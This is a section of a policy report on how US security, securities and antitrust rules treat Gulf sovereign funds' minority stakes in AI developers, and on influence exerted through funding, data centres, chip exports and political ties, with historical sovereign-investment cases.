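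## Other US tests: classified contracts, securities filings and antitrust

The Defense Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the antitrust agencies each define passivity in their own way, and none uses CFIUS's definition. A listed company cannot choose who buys its traded shares, but it may have to report its foreign owners to the Defense Department if it wants classified work. The SEC requires investors to report holdings above 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and lets passive investors use a shorter form. The antitrust agencies require advance notice of many large share purchases, unless the buyer is acquiring the shares only as an investment.

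### Classified contracts

An American company needs a facility clearance before it can receive classified information. To get one, it must be free of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) or agree to measures that mitigate it. Federal regulations (32 CFR Part 117) set out the contractor's duties, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them to most military suppliers.

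The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency asks whether a foreign interest has power over the company that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. The matching rule for government agencies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, covers such power even if the foreign interest has never used it, and the power can come from an ability to "control or influence" the choice of a single director.

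The agency also weighs the company's compliance record, the sensitivity of the information and whether a foreign government owns any part of the company. State ownership does not disqualify the company by itself, but the agency considers it from the start, unlike CFIUS in its jurisdictional tests.

#### What a contractor reports

DCSA starts from a form with nine questions, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). A company must report, among other things:

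- foreign holdings of 5 percent or more of any class of its stock
- foreign directors and managers, and any foreign power to choose them
- contracts, side letters and understandings with foreign persons
- debts to foreign persons, including to American companies that they own
- income, if one foreign person supplied at least 5 percent of revenue or all foreign persons together supplied at least 15 percent
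- anything else suggesting that a foreign person could influence the company in a way that endangers government information or contracts

The first question covers non-voting stock. Anthropic has roughly 4 billion Class N shares, so a foreign fund with 200 million of them would own 5 percent of that class but only 1.5 percent of the company. Non-voting shares make a stake look more passive to CFIUS but could also make it reportable to DCSA.

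The form's instructions add together holders from the same country, so any Anthropic shares that ATIC Third still owns would count together with MGX's.

A smaller shareholder can appear on the form because of its contracts. The question about agreements and side letters has no minimum shareholding, so a private developer with a clearance would apparently have to report an investors' rights agreement with a Gulf fund that owned 1 percent. A fund that only bought shares on Nasdaq has no such agreement.

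The income question covers the kind of dependence on one customer that CFIUS could not review at Cerebras. A cleared company in that position would have to report the dependence, and DCSA could ask the company to find other customers.

#### From a board resolution to a voting trust

If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) finds foreign ownership, control or influence at a company applying for clearance, the company is ineligible until it fixes the problem. A company that already has clearance can usually keep it during negotiations, as long as classified information seems safe. If DCSA invalidates the clearance, the company cannot bid for new classified contracts, though its government customer can let it continue existing ones, according to the version of Part 117 in the Federal Register (2020).

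The remedy depends largely on the foreign owner's power over the board.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minority holder that cannot choose a director | Board resolution | The company's directors certify that the owner will have no access to classified information |
| Minority holder entitled to a director | Security control agreement | At least one US citizen with a security clearance joins the board as an outside director |
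| Owner with effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps some directors, but not a majority |
| Owner with effective control, where stronger separation is needed | Proxy agreement or voting trust | US citizens with clearances vote the owner's shares |

The board resolution is the least demanding arrangement. It names the foreign shareholders, states how much they own, and certifies that the company can exclude them from classified information and from positions that might influence its classified work. The company must report on its compliance every year. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British citizen who holds 10 percent of the votes but cannot appoint a director.

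A sovereign fund with 2 or 3 percent and no board rights would need at most this remedy for its shares alone, and possibly none. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, these remedies can become necessary at 5 percent or more, and a veto over board decisions may call for a stronger one.

DCSA has a separate tool for addressing influence that does not come from ownership. A 2023 DCSA presentation lists a "special board resolution" for minority stakes where the remaining risks are operational and related to influence. *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, published by ISI, a firm that sells compliance services, describes this resolution as much more demanding than an ordinary one. The rules also let agencies require a company to change a loan, end a contract or separate its classified work from the rest of the business. CFIUS could impose similar conditions, but only on a deal within its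 jurisdiction, whereas DCSA can act whenever the company wants to keep its clearance.

#### The AI developers

Companies can submit the form in confidence, which keeps it out of freedom-of-information releases. The public therefore does not know whether or how DCSA has assessed the Gulf funds' stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, warns that some government contracts require facility clearances and that the government could terminate those contracts if the company lost its clearances. In February 2026 the Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about reports of Chinese money in SpaceX. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed to the FOCI rules as one of the safeguards against such investments.

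The twelve Tomales Bay investors with Russian or Chinese addresses would probably not have appeared in SpaceX's answer to the 5 percent question. Even if each had invested $40 million, the largest amount on the list, together they would have owned about 1.4 percent of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation. They were more likely to appear in its answers to the form's questions about agreements and other influence, but only if SpaceX knew who they were and thought they had some influence.

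Anthropic may have less classified work at stake. The federal government blacklisted it in March 2026 over national security concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

#### Extension to unclassified contracts

Congress has told the Defense Department to check the ownership of contractors that never see classified information. The Department of Defense (2024) issued an internal instruction for these checks, and in May 2026 it proposed a contracting rule in the Federal Register (2026). The rule would cover contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Officials could not award one until the contractor had filed the ownership form and DCSA's system listed the contractor as eligible. If the department found a risk that the contractor could reduce, the contractor would have 90 days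 to reduce it.

The proposed rule would greatly expand FOCI checks. These used to apply mainly to the 1,200 or so companies a year that obtained clearances, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* (2025). The Defense Department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 bidders and subcontractors.

The proposal might still miss many AI contracts. Commercial products and services are exempt unless a senior official decides that a contract puts sensitive data, systems or processes at risk, and the department had not chosen that official when it published the proposal. A standard chatbot subscription would probably be exempt, while a model adapted for military planning might not be. The contract's legal form also matters. OpenAI's $200 million defence award in 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement, which ordinary procurement rules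 generally do not cover.

### Securities filings

An investor that acquires more than 5 percent of a listed class of voting shares normally files Schedule 13D with the SEC, a public form that discloses the investor's source of funds, plans for the company and contracts concerning the shares. A passive investor can file the much shorter Schedule 13G if it certifies that it does not hold the shares with the "purpose or effect of changing or influencing the control" of the company, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Provides New Guidance on Schedule 13G Eligibility* (2025) explains.

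An investor that loses its passive status must file the long form. It does not have to sell its shares, and it can keep pressing the company as long as it discloses its plans.

The evidence that an investor is passive is mostly its conduct. For years, SEC staff accepted that an investor could discuss subjects such as executive pay with managers and remain passive. In February 2025 they issued new guidance distinguishing discussion from pressure. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G*, an investor can explain its views and how they may inform its vote, but may lose passive status by pressing managers to take specific measures or change a policy.

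The staff's main examples involve director elections. An investor could lose eligibility for the short form if it tells managers, or merely implies, that it will oppose their candidates unless they change the company's environmental policy. Gibson Dunn's *The Passive/Aggressive Investor* (2025) concluded that the guidance had widened the range of conduct that counts as influencing control. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest American fund managers, briefly paused their meetings with companies after the guidance came out.

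Those examples fit a frontier developer poorly. A sovereign fund's threat to vote against Anthropic's directors is weak because the founders can outvote it. A threat to stay out of the next fundraising round would be stronger, but the guidance does not clearly address it. The guidance's general wording about pressure could cover such a threat, especially since the SEC defines control as power over a company's management and policies, whatever the source of that power, including contracts.

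A Schedule 13G is also weaker evidence of passivity than it looks, because investors that crossed 5 percent before a company listed can usually file one without certifying anything about their intentions. If OpenAI goes public and MGX turns out to own 6 percent, its first filing might disclose the size of its stake but not its intentions.

Holders of non-voting shares generally file neither form, because the SEC's rule leaves out non-voting classes. The rule does count shares that an investor can convert into voting stock within 60 days. Anthropic's Class N shares generally convert only on a sale, so they probably fall outside the rule. A fund could own a tenth of Class N without filing a Schedule 13G, although a cleared company would have to report such a holding to DCSA.

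Another form, the 13F, may soon show smaller stakes. Managers with at least $100 million of US-listed shares must generally use it to publish their holdings every quarter, and Saudi Arabia's PIF and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala already do. The first reports to include Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027. If MGX has to file, its report should show how many Class A shares it holds and whether it has authority to vote them.

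### Antitrust notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act generally requires a buyer to notify the antitrust agencies and wait 30 days before buying voting shares that would bring its total holding in a company above a set value, about $134 million in 2026. One percent of Anthropic is worth far more than that, so a sovereign fund making any sizeable purchase of Anthropic's voting stock must either notify the agencies or qualify for an exemption.

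The relevant exemption covers buyers that will hold no more than 10 percent of the votes and are buying "solely for the purpose of investment", with no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. Since 1978 the agencies have listed conduct that can contradict this purpose, including nominating a director, proposing an action that needs shareholders' approval, asking other shareholders for their votes, and competing with the company. A buyer can vote its own shares without contradicting this purpose.

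The agencies have enforced the limit against investors with small stakes. In 2015 the FTC accused the hedge fund Third Point of relying on the exemption while asking people whether they would become chief executive or directors of Yahoo. The fund settled without a fine. In 2016 the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million over its purchases of more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oil-services companies that planned to merge. The Justice Department used ValueAct's documents to argue that the firm had intended from the start to influence the merger and the companies' strategies.

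Both cases ended in settlements, so they are better evidence of what the agencies will pursue than of what a court would decide. Still, the ValueAct case is a warning for sovereign funds, because an internal memo describing a stake as a way to bring data centres to the fund's country could undermine the exemption even if the fund never mentioned the idea to the developer. Violations can cost more than $50,000 a day.

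A fund would need nearly 47 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares to reach the 10 percent limit. Antitrust rules weight shares by the proportion of directors they help elect, and the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. A fund with 4 percent of Class A has about 2 percent of the general vote, which becomes 0.9 percent after weighting.

Humain would find it harder than MGX to claim the exemption, because the agencies could see its AI business as a competitor of xAI. MGX's small holdings in rival developers are weaker evidence of competition. The law keeps notifications confidential, so it is not publicly known whether either company filed one.

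Buying non-voting shares requires no notification. Foreign governments and their agencies are also exempt, except for state-owned corporations engaged in commerce. MGX is probably such a corporation, while QIA, a government authority, could argue that it is not.

An investor can lose the antitrust exemption and still be passive under securities law. According to JD Supra, SEC staff confirmed in their 2025 guidance that trying to influence managers on a particular subject can end the exemption without by itself barring the investor from Schedule 13G.

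### A 3 percent holder under all four tests

Suppose a Gulf state's fund holds 3 percent of the votes in a listed developer that handles classified work and users' personal data. The fund bought the shares only for their return and has no special rights. Later, its managers warn the developer that they will vote against its directors unless it builds a data centre in their country.

That threat would not be passive under CFIUS's definition, but CFIUS could review the stake only if the fund had control or a covered-investment right. Under the SEC's rules, the threat would count as pressure on management, but the fund holds less than 5 percent and has nothing to file. The antitrust exemption depends on a buyer's intent at the time of purchase, so the threat would put the exemption at risk for the fund's next purchase but not for the shares it already holds. DCSA would have the most freedom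 to respond, although its powers apply to the developer, not the fund.

| Test | What it asks | Fund only holds its shares | Fund makes the threat | Main consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Could the fund control the developer, or does it have certain rights in a sensitive business? | Not reviewable | Probably not reviewable, unless the fund gains a part in the decision | Conditions on the stake, or a forced sale |
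| FOCI | Could a foreign interest endanger classified information or contracts? | No remedy, or an ordinary board resolution | Developer probably has to report it, and may need a special board resolution | Developer loses access to classified work |
| Securities filings | Does a holder above 5 percent of a voting class seek to influence control? | No Schedule 13D or 13G | No Schedule 13D or 13G | Long public form in place of the short one |
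| Antitrust | Is the buyer of up to 10 percent of the votes solely an investor? | Exempt from notification | Next purchase of voting shares probably needs notification | Waiting period, and daily fines for failing to notify |

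## Influence that does not run through the shares

Of the four tests, only the FOCI rules cover much beyond an investor's shares, and they apply only to a developer that wants classified work. A government can also influence a developer by offering it more money, renting it a data centre, buying its products or bargaining with Washington over chips, and it could do most of this without owning any shares.

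### The promise of more money

In a leaked July 2025 memo, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). Amodei wanted any investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the Gulf investors would gain no leverage.

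He did not expect those limits to be enough. He wrote that the "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" would give the funds some soft power and make their other requests harder to resist. He also worried that the largest sums might be hard to get "without agreeing to some of these other things". Those things presumably included data centres in the Gulf, which OpenAI was already planning.

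Amodei argued for taking the money anyway because his competitors were taking it. If every developer had refused Gulf money, he reasoned, none would have fallen behind, but once one accepted, the others had to accept too or train their next models with less. He called this a "race to the bottom" and wrote that Anthropic was now stuck with it. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined President Trump on his tour of the Gulf that May, but nobody from Anthropic did.

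A fund's soft power depends on how easily the developer could replace its money. Suppose a developer is selling $30 billion of new shares, and a fund that had offered $5 billion withdraws. If other investors will replace it only when the price of all the shares is cut by 2 percent, the developer raises $29.4 billion, so satisfying the fund is worth at most $600 million to the developer. If other investors would pay the full price, satisfying the fund is worth nothing. Managers may not be this calculating, and a prominent fund's exit could frighten other buyers, but a company with many willing investors has little to fear from losing any one of them.

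#### Anthropic after its listing

By that measure, Anthropic is much safer than it was when Amodei wrote. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it listed. In the first half of 2026, it took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent. Zinner reports that it expects to keep $117 billion from the IPO and the private sale held alongside it. Added to the $122 billion, that makes roughly $239 billion, more than three times the payments due on its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026.

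Anthropic also had other buyers. The IPO alone brought it $91.6 billion, the company announced, and chip and cloud companies bought all the shares in the private sale. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this money in another form. Orders from the public came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Gulf News. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.

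MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 but supplied little of the money. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. If MGX paid less than $1 billion, it provided at most about 3 percent of the round.

That figure also casts doubt on the earlier estimate that MGX paid about $11 billion for its whole stake. An investment of under $1 billion in February would have gained less than $2 billion by the end of the first day's trading, so about $18 billion of MGX's gain came from shares it acquired at other times. One possible source is the block that ATIC Third bought from FTX in 2024, when Anthropic was worth about a sixtieth of its IPO valuation. If Mubadala passed those shares to MGX, they could explain most of the gain, and Abu Dhabi would have one large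 stake instead of two. This is a guess, and MGX attributes its low average price to buying across several rounds.

Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic must pay 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's $239 billion in cash covers a little over a quarter of its roughly $900 billion in total commitments. If the remaining $660 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $66 billion a year, which is more than its current revenue. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion at an annual rate.

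Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, so customers may well pay for its spending commitments. But one investor described the company's spending to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. If growth stalls, Anthropic will need investors again, and Amodei's warning will apply much as it did in 2025. A Gulf fund would still be only one of many possible buyers. MGX's entire $49 billion first fund would pay for about 5 percent of Anthropic's commitments, although MGX eventually wants more than $100 billion under management, according to Bloomberg Law.

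#### OpenAI's position

OpenAI is more exposed, because it has no listed shares to sell and its operating loss was still widening in late 2026. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the emirate's government, sovereign investors and energy companies were involved. At the same time, funds from the region were reportedly in talks to join a new funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

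This looks like the bundle that worried Amodei, in which the investment and the other business arrive together. The timing alone does not show that one was a condition of the other, because OpenAI would want customers in Abu Dhabi anyway and Gulf funds have wanted OpenAI's shares for years.

#### Whether investors have used it

No public evidence shows a sovereign fund threatening to withhold money from a frontier developer. The closest thing to a test of informal investor pressure came in early 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reported that the investors had opposite views. No Gulf fund is known to have taken a side. By June the Pentagon was still moving its work off Anthropic's models, so whatever the investors said had not settled the dispute.

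A developer can weaken this channel by raising money from many sources well before it needs it, as Anthropic has now done. It could also keep staff who seek investment from a fund out of decisions about that fund's country, though this would be hard to apply to a chief executive, who usually does both.

### Abu Dhabi as landlord

Stargate UAE is a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi led by OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and G42, according to EnterpriseAM. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* puts its planned capacity at one gigawatt, within a five-gigawatt campus. Nagraj (2026) reported in December, in *UAE–US AI Campus*, that the first two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, were complete. If an advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, those buildings could run about 100,000 chips.

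A shareholder agreement covers only one of the parts that Abu Dhabi plays in such a project.

| Role | Who fills it | What it can offer or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | MGX | Money in later rounds |
| Builder | G42 | Space, and the speed of construction |
| Power supplier | State-owned utilities | Electricity, and its price |
| Customer | Government departments and state companies | Contracts |
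| Regulator | The governments of the UAE and Abu Dhabi | Permits, and rules on data and speech |

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, and other members of the ruling family or their officials run the ministries and the agencies that issue permits. If OpenAI displeased them, they could put pressure on it without mentioning the shares. They could delay a permit by six months or have a ministry buy a rival's chatbot, and OpenAI might never learn whether the delay was meant as a signal.

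The UAE also depends on American companies. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the country to sell AI services abroad, EconoTimes reports, and it cannot do that from the campus without chips, software and tenants, most of them American. If the landlord mistreated OpenAI, it would frighten off the companies it hopes will fill the other four gigawatts. Emirati leverage also depends on how much of its computing a developer gets from Abu Dhabi. A developer could manage without a twentieth of its computing, but would have to listen to Emirati officials if the share were a third. The campus has only just opened, and there is no known case of Emirati officials using it to press a tenant.

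A data centre also puts the developer's model weights at risk. To answer customers' questions from Abu Dhabi, a developer has to load its model onto chips there, so a copy of the weights sits in a building that a Gulf state company built. The standard clauses that deny a foreign shareholder technical information do not address this risk. Encryption and American operators make theft harder, but Abu Dhabi controls the land, the power lines and the police.

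CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a lease in Abu Dhabi, because the lease is not an investment in an American business. The main American safeguard is export control. The US government decides which chips can go to the campus and on what terms, and it can stop further shipments. But the export control on model weights ended in November 2026, along with the Diffusion Rule.

#### Similar arrangements

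Humain, a shareholder in xAI's parent, would also become xAI's landlord under plans the two companies announced in November 2025 for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Humain had earlier said it was buying 18,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

MGX has moved into the same business outside the Gulf. With partners, it bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it, as Varghese reports. In France, it plans up to three gigawatts of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access. These terms show how a landlord can favour one developer over another, and Mistral competes with all three American companies in which MGX owns shares. CFIUS can review purchases like that of Aligned if they give a foreign investor control, so the American data centres are less of a gap in oversight than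 those in the Gulf.

Anthropic seems to have kept further away. In July 2026, CNBC named companies that were getting easier treatment for equipment in the UAE, including OpenAI, xAI and most of the large cloud companies, but not Anthropic. Anthropic could still serve Gulf customers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft data centers there, and its model weights would then face much the same risk.

### Chips and investment pledges

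The UAE and the United States have negotiated investment and chips together. In March 2025, when Tahnoon visited Washington, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, both countries' presidents attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the project as part of a new government-to-government partnership under which G42 would lead a group of American partners in building and investing in AI infrastructure. Press reports that autumn linked the first licences for Nvidia chips to matching Emirati investment in the United States.

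On 10 July 2026 Commerce went much further, letting the UAE government and a list of approved companies, including G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and xAI, obtain advanced chips in the country without licences (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Commerce also moved the UAE out of two country groups that face stricter controls and into a more favoured one (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The new grouping does not lift the licence requirement for advanced chips, from which only the named entities are exempt.

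MGX received less. It is not an approved entity, so it still needs licences, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that, under one sentence of the 17-page rule, officials will "favorably review" applications to send chips or servers to the UAE when MGX is involved. Controls on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone, including G42.

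#### Why Washington agreed

Investment was at most part of the reason the United States eased export controls on chips for the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including in the war against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chips as a reward for military help. Baker McKenzie lists two further reasons in the rule: the UAE's promises to protect sensitive technology, and its close commercial ties with the United States, which is the stated reason closest to Emirati investment.

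The war is a good explanation for the timing, but a poor one for why one sentence singles out an investment firm. MGX buys data centres and, according to Dina, its fund is investing in chips, so it may simply have asked for help with equipment it expected to need.

*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an Italian newspaper analysis, reports that Washington also requires G42 to "become American" within nine months in return. It also reports critics' fears that China could rent the computing power. Moving G42's legal home to the United States would not lead CFIUS to treat MGX as an American investor, but it would put more of G42's assets and managers within reach of American courts.

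#### What the bargain means for developers

A developer that plans to use computing in Abu Dhabi benefits when Washington allows more chip exports there. OpenAI and xAI therefore have their own reasons to lobby for what the Emirati government wants, even if no shareholder asks them to. This is probably the most effective form of influence in the arrangement and the hardest to object to, since a company is entitled to lobby for its business.

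A Gulf government on good terms with Washington could also try to persuade it to use its power over a developer on the Gulf government's behalf. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models showed how quickly US officials can harm a developer, though there is no evidence that a Gulf state was involved.

The bargain restrains Abu Dhabi as well. If American officials caught MGX extracting secrets from a developer, they could cut off access to the chips that a five-gigawatt campus depends on. The secrets would have to be very valuable to justify that risk. But the threat depends on the officials' willingness to carry it out, and Washington also wants Emirati investment and military help.

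A UAE delegation was trying to deepen the country's links with American companies when Anthropic listed in New York in November, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

### Business ties with the Trump family

MGX's $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance brought business to World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. MGX paid in World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. A stablecoin issuer invests the dollars it receives and usually keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million for each year the tokens stayed in circulation.

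The second tie is a direct shareholding. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said in July 2026 that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty. She added, citing President Trump's financial disclosure, that he had made $263 million from the deal. She called the new export rule "corrupt" and demanded testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Other Democratic senators asked for hearings on whether the investments had affected decisions on chips and arms.

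World Liberty has said that Trump took no part in the sale of the stake. The White House has said that his children manage his assets and that he has no conflict of interest. CNBC found no evidence in the export rule that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty had influenced Commerce.

The lack of evidence in the rule means little, because nobody would write such a motive into a federal regulation. Emails or sworn testimony would be better evidence either way. It is publicly known that people who wanted decisions from the US government made large deals with a company tied to the president's family, and later got decisions they liked. The war, the defence partnership and the administration's general wish to sell American chips could each have led to the same decisions.

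These deals gave MGX no power over Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. They matter for the passive stakes because the president has the final say on forcing a foreign investor to sell. Developers and the public have to trust that he would treat MGX like any other fund, and the business ties make that harder to believe, even if the denials are true.

### Shares in three rivals

MGX may be able to compare the confidential plans of competing developers. Varghese reports that its directors discussed all three companies at their October 2026 meeting. The directors may have relied only on press reports, but they could also have seen any confidential figures MGX held.

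A common owner may also want different things from an investor in a single company. Suppose MGX owned 2 percent of both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic took from OpenAI a customer worth $1 billion in profit, MGX would gain $20 million on one holding and lose $20 million on the other. If both companies raised their prices and each earned $1 billion more, MGX would gain $40 million. It would therefore have less reason than a single-company investor to want either company to undercut the other.

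Economists disagree about whether common ownership affects real companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were about 3 to 7 percent higher on the average route because the same fund managers owned shares in competing airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the evidence and found no such effect. The airlines' common owners also held far larger stakes than MGX holds in Anthropic, where the founders have little reason to give up their own profits to benefit a small shareholder's other investments.

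MGX also has reasons not to want a quieter market. It owns data centres, so it profits when developers spend more on computing. It also owns shares in SpaceX, which leases computing capacity to Anthropic, as Tully notes. Because MGX owns part of Anthropic too, it loses a little on one holding and gains a little on the other when Anthropic pays SpaceX. An accident that discredited the whole industry would hurt MGX more than it would hurt an investor in one developer, so MGX might prefer developers to be cautious.

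Investing in several competing developers probably reduces MGX's influence over each one. Its stakes are smaller than if it had backed one developer, and each developer has a reason to be careful about what it tells a shareholder that also owns part of its competitors. EnterpriseAM compares MGX's approach to the UAE's own policy of being a neutral partner to all, at a time when investing in one developer often looks like taking sides. A reputation for neutrality is valuable to MGX. If it bullied Anthropic, then OpenAI and SpaceX would hear about it and might turn down its money in the next round.

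Holding stakes in more than one AI developer could give MGX more influence. A fund with a single AI holding can only threaten to withhold its next investment, but MGX can offer the same money to a competitor, which is a much stronger threat when both developers are short of money at once.

### The critics and the companies' defence

The Intercept accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and condemned the Chinese Communist Party for using AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack governments. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of Anthropic. Amodei had also written in a 2024 essay that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

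Anthropic's CEO admitted in a 2025 memo that Gulf investment would "enrich dictators", and called this a real downside. He answered that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He could also argue that Gulf money turned away by Anthropic would probably have gone to competitors he considered less careful.

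The evidence supports the critics' charge that these investments enrich an authoritarian government. MGX's $20 billion gain belongs largely to Abu Dhabi's state and its partners. Even a strictly passive stake would have produced the same profit, so non-voting shares and side letters do not address this objection.

Much less evidence supports the charge of influence. Defenders of the stakes can say that nobody has shown a frontier developer changing a decision because a sovereign investor asked. Several events come close enough to such a case to test that claim.

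Anthropic's reversal on Gulf money is one example of influence that does not depend on shares. The prospect of capital from Gulf funds changed the company's policy, though no fund is known to have asked for the change. A second possible example is that the May 2026 policy paper does not discuss the Gulf, which could reflect either fear of offending MGX or a belief that China is the greater danger.

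OpenAI's growing business in Abu Dhabi is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that passive stakes bring no influence. MGX backed OpenAI's American data-centre venture in January 2025, and OpenAI announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi that May. In November 2026 it signed its agreements with the emirate while funds from the region discussed its next funding round. One would expect this pattern if Gulf investment brought soft power, but also if OpenAI simply needed electricity and customers wherever it could find them. Without the negotiating records, outsiders cannot tell how much the investment contributed.

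The defence is therefore still accurate about the public evidence. It is less reassuring than it seems, because private requests and managers' guesses about what an investor wants rarely leave any. The outcome of the Pentagon dispute is a little more reassuring, since Anthropic held an unpopular position for months even though doing so caused the company considerable harm.

Better evidence would not be expensive to produce. A developer could log every request from a state investor, its government or its companies, record the answer it gave, and have an outside auditor publish a summary each year. The log would include a fund chair's request for a data centre during a fundraising call, if someone on the call wrote it down, but not decisions the developer made by guessing what the investor wanted.

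## What earlier sovereign investments show

Sovereign funds have not owned shares in frontier developers long enough to show how they behave when a company is in trouble or their government badly wants something. But they have bought shares in banks and other listed companies for decades, and economists have studied more than a thousand of those purchases.

### The 2007 and 2008 stakes in Western finance

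State funds invested tens of billions of dollars in American and European financial firms in 2007 and 2008, which led Gilson and Milhaupt to propose suspending the voting rights of shares held by states. The firms described several of these stakes in much the same terms that AI developers now use.

#### China and Blackstone

In May 2007 Blackstone, an American investment firm about to go public, announced that a new Chinese state fund would pay $3 billion for non-voting units, a partnership's equivalent of shares (Blackstone, 2007). The fund, soon named China Investment Corporation (CIC), paid 4.5 percent less per unit than public investors. It agreed to own less than 10 percent of Blackstone immediately after the listing and to hold its units for at least four years.

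That limit applied only at the listing. CIC's stake grew from 9.4 percent to 12.5 percent by 2008, as Greg Isaacson recounts in *CIC Exits 11-Year Blackstone Investment After Learning to Love Alternative Assets* (2018). The investment went badly at first. In its annual report for 2010, Blackstone (2011) valued its non-voting units at $1.04 billion in mid-2010, about a third of what CIC had originally paid. There is no public sign that CIC responded by trying to change how Blackstone was run. It sold its stake gradually and had none left by February 2018.

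But the two did a great deal of business with each other. Four months after announcing CIC's investment, Blackstone agreed to put up to $600 million into China National Bluestar, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned chemical company. It was Blackstone's first major investment in China, according to its law firm, Simpson Thacher (2007). Isaacson reports that CIC and Blackstone later worked together on at least $15 billion of property deals, including CIC's purchase of a European warehouse business from Blackstone for $13.8 billion. CIC remained a Blackstone client after selling its stake.

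The shares may have led to this business, but Blackstone had obvious reasons to want Chinese deals and a very rich client anyway. Neither the lack of votes nor the sale of the stake limited the relationship.

#### Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Citigroup

In November 2007 Citigroup, needing capital after heavy losses on mortgages, sold $7.5 billion of securities to the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), one of the emirate's sovereign funds. ADIA agreed to own no more than 4.9 percent of the bank and got no special rights, no role in management and no right to name a director, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Citigroup in $7.5 Billion Equity Sale to Abu Dhabi* (2007). Citigroup called the investment passive, as The New York Sun's *Abu Dhabi To Gain 4.9% Stake in Citigroup* reported.

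The securities paid 11 percent a year, but ADIA had to exchange them for ordinary shares in 2010 and 2011, at prices between $31.83 and $37.24, according to FinanceAsia. By early 2010 the shares traded at about $4. Even at the lowest exchange price, ADIA's $7.5 billion bought only 236 million shares, worth less than $1 billion at that market price.

ADIA took Citigroup to arbitration in December 2009, accusing the bank of misleading it and seeking to cancel the deal or receive more than $4 billion in damages. The arbitrators ruled for Citigroup in 2011. ADIA was a passive investor, and the dispute was over its own losses rather than how the bank should operate.

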